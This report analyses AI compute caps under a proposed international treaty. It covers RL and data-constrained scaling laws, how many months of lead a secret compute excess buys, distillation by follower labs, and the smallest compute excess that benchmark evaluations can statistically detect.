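Newer results leave the position of the ceiling uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both formulas fitted the early data about equally well. When the runs continued to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning.

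Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports steady gains on a logarithmic scale as RL continued, including on tasks the model wasn't trained on. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a system designed to produce such gains over many thousands of steps. The gains could still level off, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight on that scale.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied scaling outside language models by training agents to play two video games. Each tenfold increase in compute raised playing strength by 224 Elo points in one game and 241 in the other, so an agent with twice its rival's compute would outscore it about 60% of the time. The trend held up to a hundred times the compute used to fit it. But in one of the games, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues doubt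 that every RL environment has a scaling law.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for a treaty because it varies both pretraining and RL. The researchers pretrained small models on human chess games, then used RL to train them on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster during RL. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths. For chess, the fitted scaling law put the best share of compute for RL at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, the best model size at a larger compute budget.

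RL gains can also be narrower than benchmark scores suggest. When Shen and colleagues gave their larger models 16 tries at each puzzle, RL hardly increased the share they solved at least once, and more pretraining often helped more. Cheng and colleagues' models did better on a single try at maths problems after RL, but often solved fewer of them when given 1,024 tries. On one planning task, though, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. A state that can run thousands of attempts and check them automatically, for example when searching for software flaws, may therefore gain less from extra RL than single-try scores suggest. Ord adds in a later comment that RL mainly improves the skills that developers can check and choose to train, so benchmarks are now a worse guide to other skills.

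### A two-stage budget

Suppose a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP spends 9 × 10²³ on pretraining and 10²³ on RL. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 12 points to its model's test score, as in Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond. RL can add at most 30 points, a figure invented for this example, and its gains follow Khatri and colleagues' curve with B = 1.70.

Doubling pretraining compute raises total training compute by 90% and adds 3.6 points. Doubling RL compute raises the total by only 10%, and the gain depends on how much RL training the model has already had.

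| RL compute so far | Share of possible RL gain already made | Points from 10% more total compute, all spent on RL | Points from twice the total compute, extra all spent on RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of C_mid | 9% | 4.5 | 23 |
| Equal to C_mid | 50% | 7.9 | 14 |
| Eight times C_mid | 97% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The same additions would bring 0.5 and 3.9 points if spent on pretraining instead. Exceeding the cap by 10% can therefore add more points than doubling the whole budget, if the extra 10% goes to a stage with room to improve and the doubling doesn't. The example treats the stages as independent, so it understates the value of pretraining if Shen and colleagues' results hold for large models.

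A developer could get most of the largest gains in the table without exceeding the cap. If its RL compute is only at C_mid, it could improve its model by moving compute from pretraining to RL. On these assumptions, the best split is about 58% pretraining and 42% RL. From there, 10% more compute adds only 0.8 points and doubling compute adds 5.6, if the developer also splits the larger budget well. These gains are about one and a half times what the pretraining slope alone would give.

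Further training of an existing model is different, because the pretraining is already done. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If a GPU-hour of RL performs as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining, that is roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15% of a 10²⁴ cap. A state could use that much compute on a downloaded model and gain far more capability than the pretraining slope predicts, provided the model had not already had much RL. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models, which would rule out a run of that size but allow a run two-thirds as large.

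## How limited training data reduces the value of extra compute

The estimates so far have assumed that a developer with more compute can also find more fresh text. A developer who can't gains less capability from each additional operation. This loss is negligible for a small violation of a compute cap and substantial for a very large one. However, a state training near the lowest caps that treaty drafters have proposed would have far more text than it needed.

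### What happens when only compute grows

The Chinchilla law splits the reducible loss into two parts, one from having too few parameters and one from having limited training text. A larger model shrinks only the first, which makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss in a compute-optimal run, or 45% with the original estimates of α and β. The limited text accounts for the other 55%.

Suppose a state starts from such a run, has no more text, and spends r times the compute on a model r times as large. The fraction of the reducible loss that remains is

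0.548 + 0.452 × r^−0.34.

If the text could grow too, the fraction would be r^−0.154. The last column of the table shows how much compute would give the same loss if text were plentiful. (These and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

| Compute ratio | Reducible loss left, data also grows | Reducible loss left, data fixed | Equivalent ratio with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
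| 1.1 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.905 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.755 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.493 | 0.643 | 18 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.548 | 50 |

Starting from a compute-optimal model, the data limit hardly affects the benefit of a small addition of compute. At the optimum, a little more compute lowers the loss by the same amount whether the developer uses it for more parameters or more text, because otherwise the developer could improve the model by moving compute from one to the other. But as the model grows, less and less of the error comes from its size, and adding parameters doesn't reduce the error that comes from limited text.

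With Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454, doubling compute on fixed data makes the tasks a model can complete 1.34 times as long, compared with 1.37 times when data isn't limited. A hundredfold increase in compute makes them 3.7 times as long instead of 8.1. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted parameters give similar results. Under those parameters, a hundredfold increase on fixed data has the same effect as a 19-fold increase without the data limit, and an unlimited increase has the same effect as a 56-fold one.

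The formula probably overstates how well very large models perform. It assumes that extra parameters help equally however little text there is, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would help as much with one token of training data as with a billion. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds that the formula can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with a hundred times the parameters also costs about a hundred times as much to run, whereas a developer with enough text would make the model only about eight times as large.

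### Reading the same text again

A state short of text can train on the same text more than once, which is better than putting all its extra compute into a bigger model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, measured how well this works using more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one of the largest tests, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. According to the paper's fitted law, using a sixth less compute with fresh text would raise the loss by about the same amount.

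They assume that each repetition teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the text is worth as much as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the fit put it at about 15.4. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen passes 10.6 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

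A similar formula, with a constant of 5.3, discounts parameters beyond what the text can support, so excess parameters lose their value faster than repeated text does. If a state divides its extra compute well between model size and passes over the text, these formulas imply that doubling compute helps as much as a 1.97-fold increase would with plentiful text. A tenfold increase is equivalent to an 8.4-fold one, and a hundredfold increase to about a 43-fold one. Repeating text therefore recovers much of the value that a large violation would otherwise lose to the data limit.

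### Where more compute starts to hurt

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies that extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice they can be harmful, and the team left runs that got worse out of the fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is

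P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. Overfitting gets worse with more passes, and with more parameters for each unique token.

The team then used several scaling laws to work out how best to use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on 500 million tokens, and trained a model to match each law's answer. Muennighoff and colleagues' law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model's loss was 0.09 nats lower.

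*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares training runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text, rather than relying on a fitted law, for models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal figure, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this happened after about ten passes.

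They also predicted the best use of compute when the amount of text is fixed. For 500 million tokens, loss stopped improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text, and compute beyond that made it worse. Reaching that point took about 43 times the compute of the best single-pass run on the same text. On this estimate, a state that exceeded a cap by a factor of 100 without finding more text would do better to leave half its extra compute unused.

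In other experiments, the turning point came at much higher compute. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, reproduced Lovelace and colleagues' recipe on 100 million tokens and got the lowest loss at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly 3,000 times the compute needed for a compute-optimal single pass over that much text, which is about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The recipes differ in many ways, and all these experiments used tiny amounts of text compared with a real training run. The disagreement doesn't matter for a doubling or even a tenfold increase in compute, but it does for a hundredfold increase, where the last part of the extra compute may or may not be of any use.

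### Regularisation and ensembles

Limited data reduces the value of extra compute partly because standard training settings are suited to plentiful text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. With standard settings, the lowest loss it could reach was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

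The first remedy was weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43.

The other remedy was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately whose predictions are averaged. Each model overfits in its own way, so averaging cancels some of the errors. The estimated floor was 3.17 if both the number and size of the models grew without limit. A developer using standard settings would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That figure relies on one extrapolation built on another, but the team also trained an ensemble of five models, which matched what standard settings would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

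If the 5.17-fold gain held at the scale of a treaty cap, the floor in the fixed-data calculation would drop from 0.55 to about 0.35. Unlimited compute on fixed text would then help as much as about 1,000 times the compute with plentiful text, instead of 50 times. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would use about a thousand times more text.

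Baron and colleagues made these methods more practical. They tested different training settings at 110 combinations of amount of text, model size and number of passes over the text, fitted rules for adjusting the settings as runs grow, and added the number of ensemble members to the scaling law. On 100 million tokens, loss fell from 3.27 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP to under 3.20 at 10²⁰, by which point loss under the older recipe was already rising. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a smaller improvement, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, from randomly masking some of the text during training.

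A state that modestly exceeds a cap would gain little from ensembles. Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training a second ensemble member becomes worthwhile only when compute exceeds 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOP. For U = 1.8 trillion tokens, the amount that suits a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 3,000 times the cap. The rule is only a rough guide because it comes from experiments on at most 400 million tokens, but the threshold would have to be too high by a very large factor for ensembles to be worthwhile at r = 2 or r = 10.

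### Synthetic text

Developers can also use a language model to make new text, most often by having it rewrite an existing document as, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Rewriting might help only because the model knows things that the original text doesn't contain. In that case it would be a way of copying a stronger model, which a state at the frontier can't do.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this by giving each model a rewriter of its own size, trained on the same 5 billion tokens. An outside model supplied only 1,000 sample rewrites to teach the rewriter the task. They then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of original and rewritten text. The compute budget included the rewriting but not the training of the rewriter.

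Models trained only on the original text began to overfit once the budget exceeded three passes over it. At every model size, the best mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best run on original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest budget, equivalent to 24 passes. Rewritten text helped with maths and programming at every budget, but for general question answering, the original text alone was better at budgets of up to six passes.

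It is less clear how long this benefit lasts as models grow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of up to 600 million parameters and found that repeated and paraphrased text replaces fresh text less well in larger models. Roberts and colleagues report that this law predicts no benefit from paraphrasing beyond 7 billion parameters, but their own 22-billion-parameter model did better with 32% rewritten text than with none. An outside model trained with about ten times as much compute did the rewriting, so the result doesn't show that a frontier developer could do the same with its own models.

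The type of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 models, found that the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text. Training only on model-generated, textbook-style text raised the loss in many subjects. Some mixtures containing this text also showed signs of model collapse, the gradual loss of variety when models learn from other models' output, while rephrased text did not.

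### Whether a capped run would be short of text

Under a treaty, either the cap or the supply of text could limit a state first. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of the supply. It estimates that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, based on the number of pages in Google's index and their average length. It judges that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training, and that training on the same text repeatedly could increase the effective supply up to fivefold. Epoch AI's summary of the same work, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

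Villalobos and colleagues estimate demand by assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Since C ≈ 6ND, a run then needs √(20C/6) tokens.

| Training run (FLOP) | Text needed (trillion tokens) | Share of a 300-trillion-token stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 | 0.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 | 1.9% |
| 10²⁶ | 18 | 6% |
| 10²⁷ | 58 | 19% |
| 10²⁸ | 183 | 61% |
| 10²⁹ | 577 | 192% |

A state training near a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have enough general text, even if it secretly exceeded the cap a hundredfold. Common Crawl, a free public archive of part of the web, holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, a single pass over the usable text would support a run of between 5 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could do little to limit a state's supply of text, because the text for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up only about 7 terabytes, at about four bytes per token, and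 fits on one hard drive.

Developers often train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 10²⁴ FLOP, using five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter would raise the text needed from 1.8 trillion to about 4 trillion tokens, which is still a tiny part of the available stock.

The supply of text matters more under a high cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists four with strict limits on training runs: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A state that used 100 times the compute allowed by the highest cap would ideally train on 577 trillion tokens, nearly twice the central estimate of the stock. But it could increase its text about fivefold, from 58 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. On the original Chinchilla parameters, its hundredfold increase in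 compute would then be worth as much as an increase of about 80-fold with unlimited text. If the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would be worth as much as an increase of about 33-fold.

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% and pretraining compute grows fourfold. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. Their median estimate was 2028, when a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A fixed compute cap would stop the growth in demand for text well before then, so the treaty's parties can't count on a shortage of text to limit cheating.

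Collections of text on a specialised subject can be thousands of times smaller than the web, so a covert project aimed at one narrow skill could run short of data under any cap. Extra compute can partly make up for that. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, further training on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. By repeating the text and combining eight models, they reached an average of 40.6% on three maths tests. Ordinary training on the full collection gave 39.2%.

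## How many months of progress a compute gap is worth

A government that learns of a rival's secret compute advantage will want to know its own lag, meaning the time it needs to reach the capability the rival has now, so that it can compare this with the time it needs to respond. If lawful training runs stay at a fixed cap, the lag from a secret doubling of compute is about five to seven months, and from a tenfold increase 15 to 22 months, based on central estimates of algorithmic progress. Today's developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute lag by less than 15 months, partly because they can learn from the leaders' models, but a state complying with a treaty couldn't learn from a secret model.

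### The lag formula

Suppose one state trains at the cap, C, while another secretly trains at r times the cap with the same algorithms. If better algorithms make each operation worth g times as much every year, then after t years the lawful state's run is worth C × gᵗ. It matches the secret model once C × gᵗ = r × C, so the lag in years is

lag = ln r / ln g.

For r = 2 and g = 3.5, that is 0.693/1.253 ≈ 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The table uses the central rates that Whitfill and colleagues (3.5x a year) and Ho and colleagues (6x a year) drew from the record of real models. (These and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

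| Compute ratio | Lag at 3.5x a year | Lag at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 6.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 22 months | 15 months |
| 100 | 44 months | 31 months |

A 10% excess of compute is worth three to four weeks of progress. Compute elasticity doesn't appear in the formula, but a lower elasticity gives a higher estimate of g and so a shorter lag. Across Whitfill and colleagues' full range for g, 1.9x to 37x a year, a doubling of compute is worth 2 to 13 months.

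### Where the formula breaks

The covert project may have better algorithms as well as more compute. If it finds a method that doubles the value of each operation and keeps it secret, a 10% excess in compute becomes an effective compute ratio of 2.2. At growth of 3.5x a year, the lag rises from 0.9 to 7.6 months, and the secret method accounts for nearly all of it.

The parties may also lower the cap over time, as several drafters expect. If they divide it by d each year, the lag becomes ln r / (ln g − ln d). If they halve it every year, the lag produced by doubling compute grows from 6.6 months to 15. If they lower it just fast enough to hold lawful capability constant, d equals g and the lag is infinite. The lawful state then never catches up with even a 10% excess, although that excess lets a model handle tasks only about 5% longer. The parties to a treaty that succeeds in freezing capability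 would do better to measure the capability gap itself than to express it in months.

Research may also slow down if compute for experiments stops growing, as in Whitfill and colleagues' main model. If progress starts at 3.5x a year and its logarithmic rate halves every year, all future improvement comes to a factor of about 6. The lawful state then needs 8.4 months to make up for a rival's doubling of compute, and it never makes up for a tenfold increase.

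In all these cases, the lag is the time the lawful state needs to match the rival's present model. A rival that keeps training at r times the cap, and keeps up with the same algorithms, will have a better model by then.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

Nobody has tested the formula under a treaty, but some developers already compete with far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay discusses three ways such companies might keep up.

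Labs with less compute could invent better methods, and scarcity gives them a reason to. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan described Chinese labs as focused on getting more out of limited compute. But inventing methods takes experiments, which account for most of what AI companies spend on compute. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Scaling laws, reasoning models and transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI concludes that original research probably favours the companies with more compute.

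Followers could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. DeepSeek trained one with about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the estimate for o1 is very speculative. However, even a follower that understands a new method immediately has to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copied methods evidently still need work before they can be used. Leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their models.

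The remaining option is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The evidence for it is better, though still patchy. Qwen 2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pretraining compute than usual to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on the MATH benchmark. The difference suggests that the gains are partly specific to the test. Across a wider range of benchmarks, the open model Olmo 3 beat models of similar size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

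Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. It works less well for smaller student models. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%. Students may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to become good at a range of tasks. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

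### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of lag concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its parameters came out a month earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so single readings are noisy.

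Estimates of the average lag are similar. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months using METR's time horizons.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues,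 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Popular benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open developers to keep pace on established benchmarks but finds closed models more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. He was still surprised that the closed models' lead hadn't grown, given how much more compute their developers have.

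The lag between the United States and China is harder to estimate because "compute" could mean a whole country's or a single company's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share of the chips is higher, about 18%, but more of them are weaker models, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The 72% and 10% shares amount to a roughly sevenfold gap, for which the formula gives a lag of 13 to 19 months. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, also puts the compute gap at about seven to one, but the American lead at only six to nine months.

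The compute gap between individual projects is smaller than the gap between national totals, because American chips are spread over more large companies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates a national advantage of nine to one, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart. At 3.5 to one, the formula gives 8 to 12 months, which is much closer to Wang's figure.

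*Why America Wins*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, uses the same distinction. In its scenario, China pools its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15–20%. It forecasts that China will lag by three to six months, and the formula gives three to seven. Treaty parties should therefore compare the largest project each side could assemble, as well as national stocks.

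### The dispute over catch-up speed

If followers catch up faster than the formula predicts, the value used for g may be too low. One online analysis estimated catch-up progress at about 60x a year, compared with roughly 3x in older work on pretraining. It used models released from 2023 to 2025 and tracked how the least compute used to reach each of a dozen or so capability levels fell over time. The weighted average of these trends was 57x a year, and the median was 16x. At 60x a year, doubling compute would give a lead of only two months, and ten times the compute would give only seven. At 16x, the leads would be three months and ten months.

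The trends for individual levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which is a good reason not to rely on any average of them. A critic suspected that large, inefficient models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were inflating the result, since a later model can easily match them with much less compute. When the analyst excluded them, the mean was 44x and the median was still 16x, and the critic withdrew that objection.

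Other criticisms of the analysis still hold. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so some of the apparent reduction in compute reflects higher test scores rather than greater capability. Distillation lets a small model acquire skills that took someone else's compute to develop. Reasoning training shifts some of the compute from training to use, which a count of training compute leaves out. The analysis also had to exclude many closed models because nobody outside the companies has reliably estimated their compute.

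The two sides disagreed less than the headline suggests, and both thought 3x was too low. The analyst expected 20x a year overall, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, but warned that this would overstate true catch-up progress.

Much of the remaining difference arises because the rates measure different things. Catch-up progress is measured from the first model to reach a capability, whose training often wasted compute because its developers were in a hurry or trying something new. The 3.5x and 6x rates measure how much a training run of a given size gains from better methods. A follower can benefit both from better methods and from avoiding the earlier waste, so 16x and 6x could each be right for its own purpose.

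### Why observed lags are shorter than the formula implies

Comparing individual models helps to separate these effects. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and speculatively estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba released a Qwen3 model two weeks before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and it scored 145.8 with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Ho and colleagues' mean slope, a 14-fold difference in compute should produce a gap of about 12 points, but these models were only 4 points apart. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of its compute. By the formula, this should have taken 16 to 23 months, but it took under six.

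Over the same period, the followers' training runs hardly grew, so they are a rough stand-in for a state held at a cap. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 142.2. Kimi K2.5, eight months later, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148.2. After subtracting the gain expected from the extra compute, the improvement amounts to algorithmic progress of 4x to 9x a year, depending on the elasticity. Each score has an uncertainty range of about 9 points, so this is only a loose check, but it is consistent with the rates in the lag table. The followers were catching up at about the expected speed, and they had a smaller capability gap to close than the compute gap implied.

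Distillation could explain why. If it shrinks a tenfold compute gap to an effective threefold one, the formula gives a lag of 7 to 11 months instead of 15 to 22, which is close to the lag on private benchmarks. Mozilla's data also fit this explanation. The lag it found implies that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, an advantage a developer could achieve with 2.4 to 3.4 times the compute. But Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points corresponds to 6 to 12 times the compute, which would mean followers had made up little or none of a tenfold gap. The conversion from points to time horizons is rough, and the evidence doesn't settle how much distillation has helped.

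Followers outside a treaty can also buy more chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. A follower whose training runs grew at that rate would close an effective threefold gap in four or five months. The open models of 2025 didn't follow that pattern, though their developers may have used additional chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. Under a fixed cap, a state that complied could not scale up its training runs this way.

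Raschka notes an opposite bias, which is that companies may have reached a given score privately before releasing a model, so public dates understate the true lag. This matters for a covert project, which might never release anything.

### When ideas and outputs stop flowing

When a model is secret, rivals can't train on its outputs, copy its method, or take encouragement from knowing that someone has succeeded. For a complying state facing such a model, the slower rates of 3.5x to 6x a year are therefore safer to plan with than catch-up rates of 16x or 60x, which include help from the leaders. Meanwhile, the cheating state can still read everyone else's research and use their models.

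A treaty that also restricts research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would further slow the states that comply. If the restrictions cut g to 2, their models would stay weak for longer, but a state that secretly doubled its compute would gain a full year's lead, and one that increased it tenfold would gain more than three years.

Leaks would shorten those leads. Parrack argues that the American lead over China is largely illusory as long as China could close much or all of it overnight by distilling American models or stealing their parameters. A covert lead could be lost to the same kind of theft. AI Futures Project expects that isolating researchers on a guarded base would reduce leaks but also slow the work, because many would quit.

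Distillation also gives a cheating state a way to use its gains openly. The state could train a large model in secret, have that model write a few billion tokens of worked solutions, and use them to train a declared model within the cap. Four billion tokens take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Inspectors who checked only the declared run would find its compute within the cap. To catch this, a treaty would have to require developers to show where their training data came from, and count the compute used to train any model that wrote it.

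## The smallest compute gap that evaluations can detect

Inspectors who can't find a secret training run might still notice its effects. A state could use a secret model to improve its declared ones, or understate how much compute a declared model took. Either way, the declared model would be better than the cap should allow. To prove a violation from test results, inspectors would have to show that the model is better than a lawful one, and then that extra compute is the reason. On the most common measures, they can show that it is better only if it used at least roughly three times as much compute as the lawful model, and often the gap must be much larger. Showing that compute is the reason requires knowing how the developer trained the model, which inspectors can't learn from test results. They also can't test a model that a state keeps entirely to itself.

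The minimum detectable ratio is the smallest ratio of training compute at which inspectors can distinguish its effect on test results from noise, at a stated confidence level and statistical power.

### Error bars and power

A benchmark score is only an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those the test's writers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

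SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 60% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the standard error of its score is 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction.

A comparison of two models combines their errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. It is zero if the models answered unrelated questions. If they answered the same questions, many of the same ones were probably hard for both, so ρ is positive and part of the error cancels. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question.

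A measured difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But if the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short of the threshold half the time. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for inspectors to detect it 80% of the time (80% power), so the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors.

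To turn this into a compute ratio, take two models that score about 60%, and assume that ten times the compute adds 12 points, as in Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond. With 198 questions and no correlation, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.24/198), or 4.9 points. The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 4.9 = 13.8 points, and the minimum detectable ratio is 10^(13.8/12) ≈ 14. (This and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

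| Questions | Correlation | Smallest detectable difference | Minimum detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 13.8 points | 14 |
| 198 | 0.5 | 9.8 points | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 4.3 points | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 3.1 points | 1.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 point | 1.2 |

Doubling compute adds only 3.6 points to the score. With 198 questions and no correlation between the two models' results on each question, inspectors would detect a doubling about 11% of the time. They would flag a 10% excess 5.1% of the time, barely above the test's 5% false alarm rate. To detect a doubling with 80% power, they would need about 2,900 questions, or 1,400 if the correlation is 0.5. Detecting a 10% excess with the same power would take about 153,000 questions, or 76,000 with that correlation.

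A treaty would probably need a stricter significance level than 5%. If inspectors tested 20 lawful models a year at that level, they would have a 64% chance of making at least one false accusation each year. At the 1% level, the minimum detectable ratio on 198 uncorrelated questions rises from 14 to 25.

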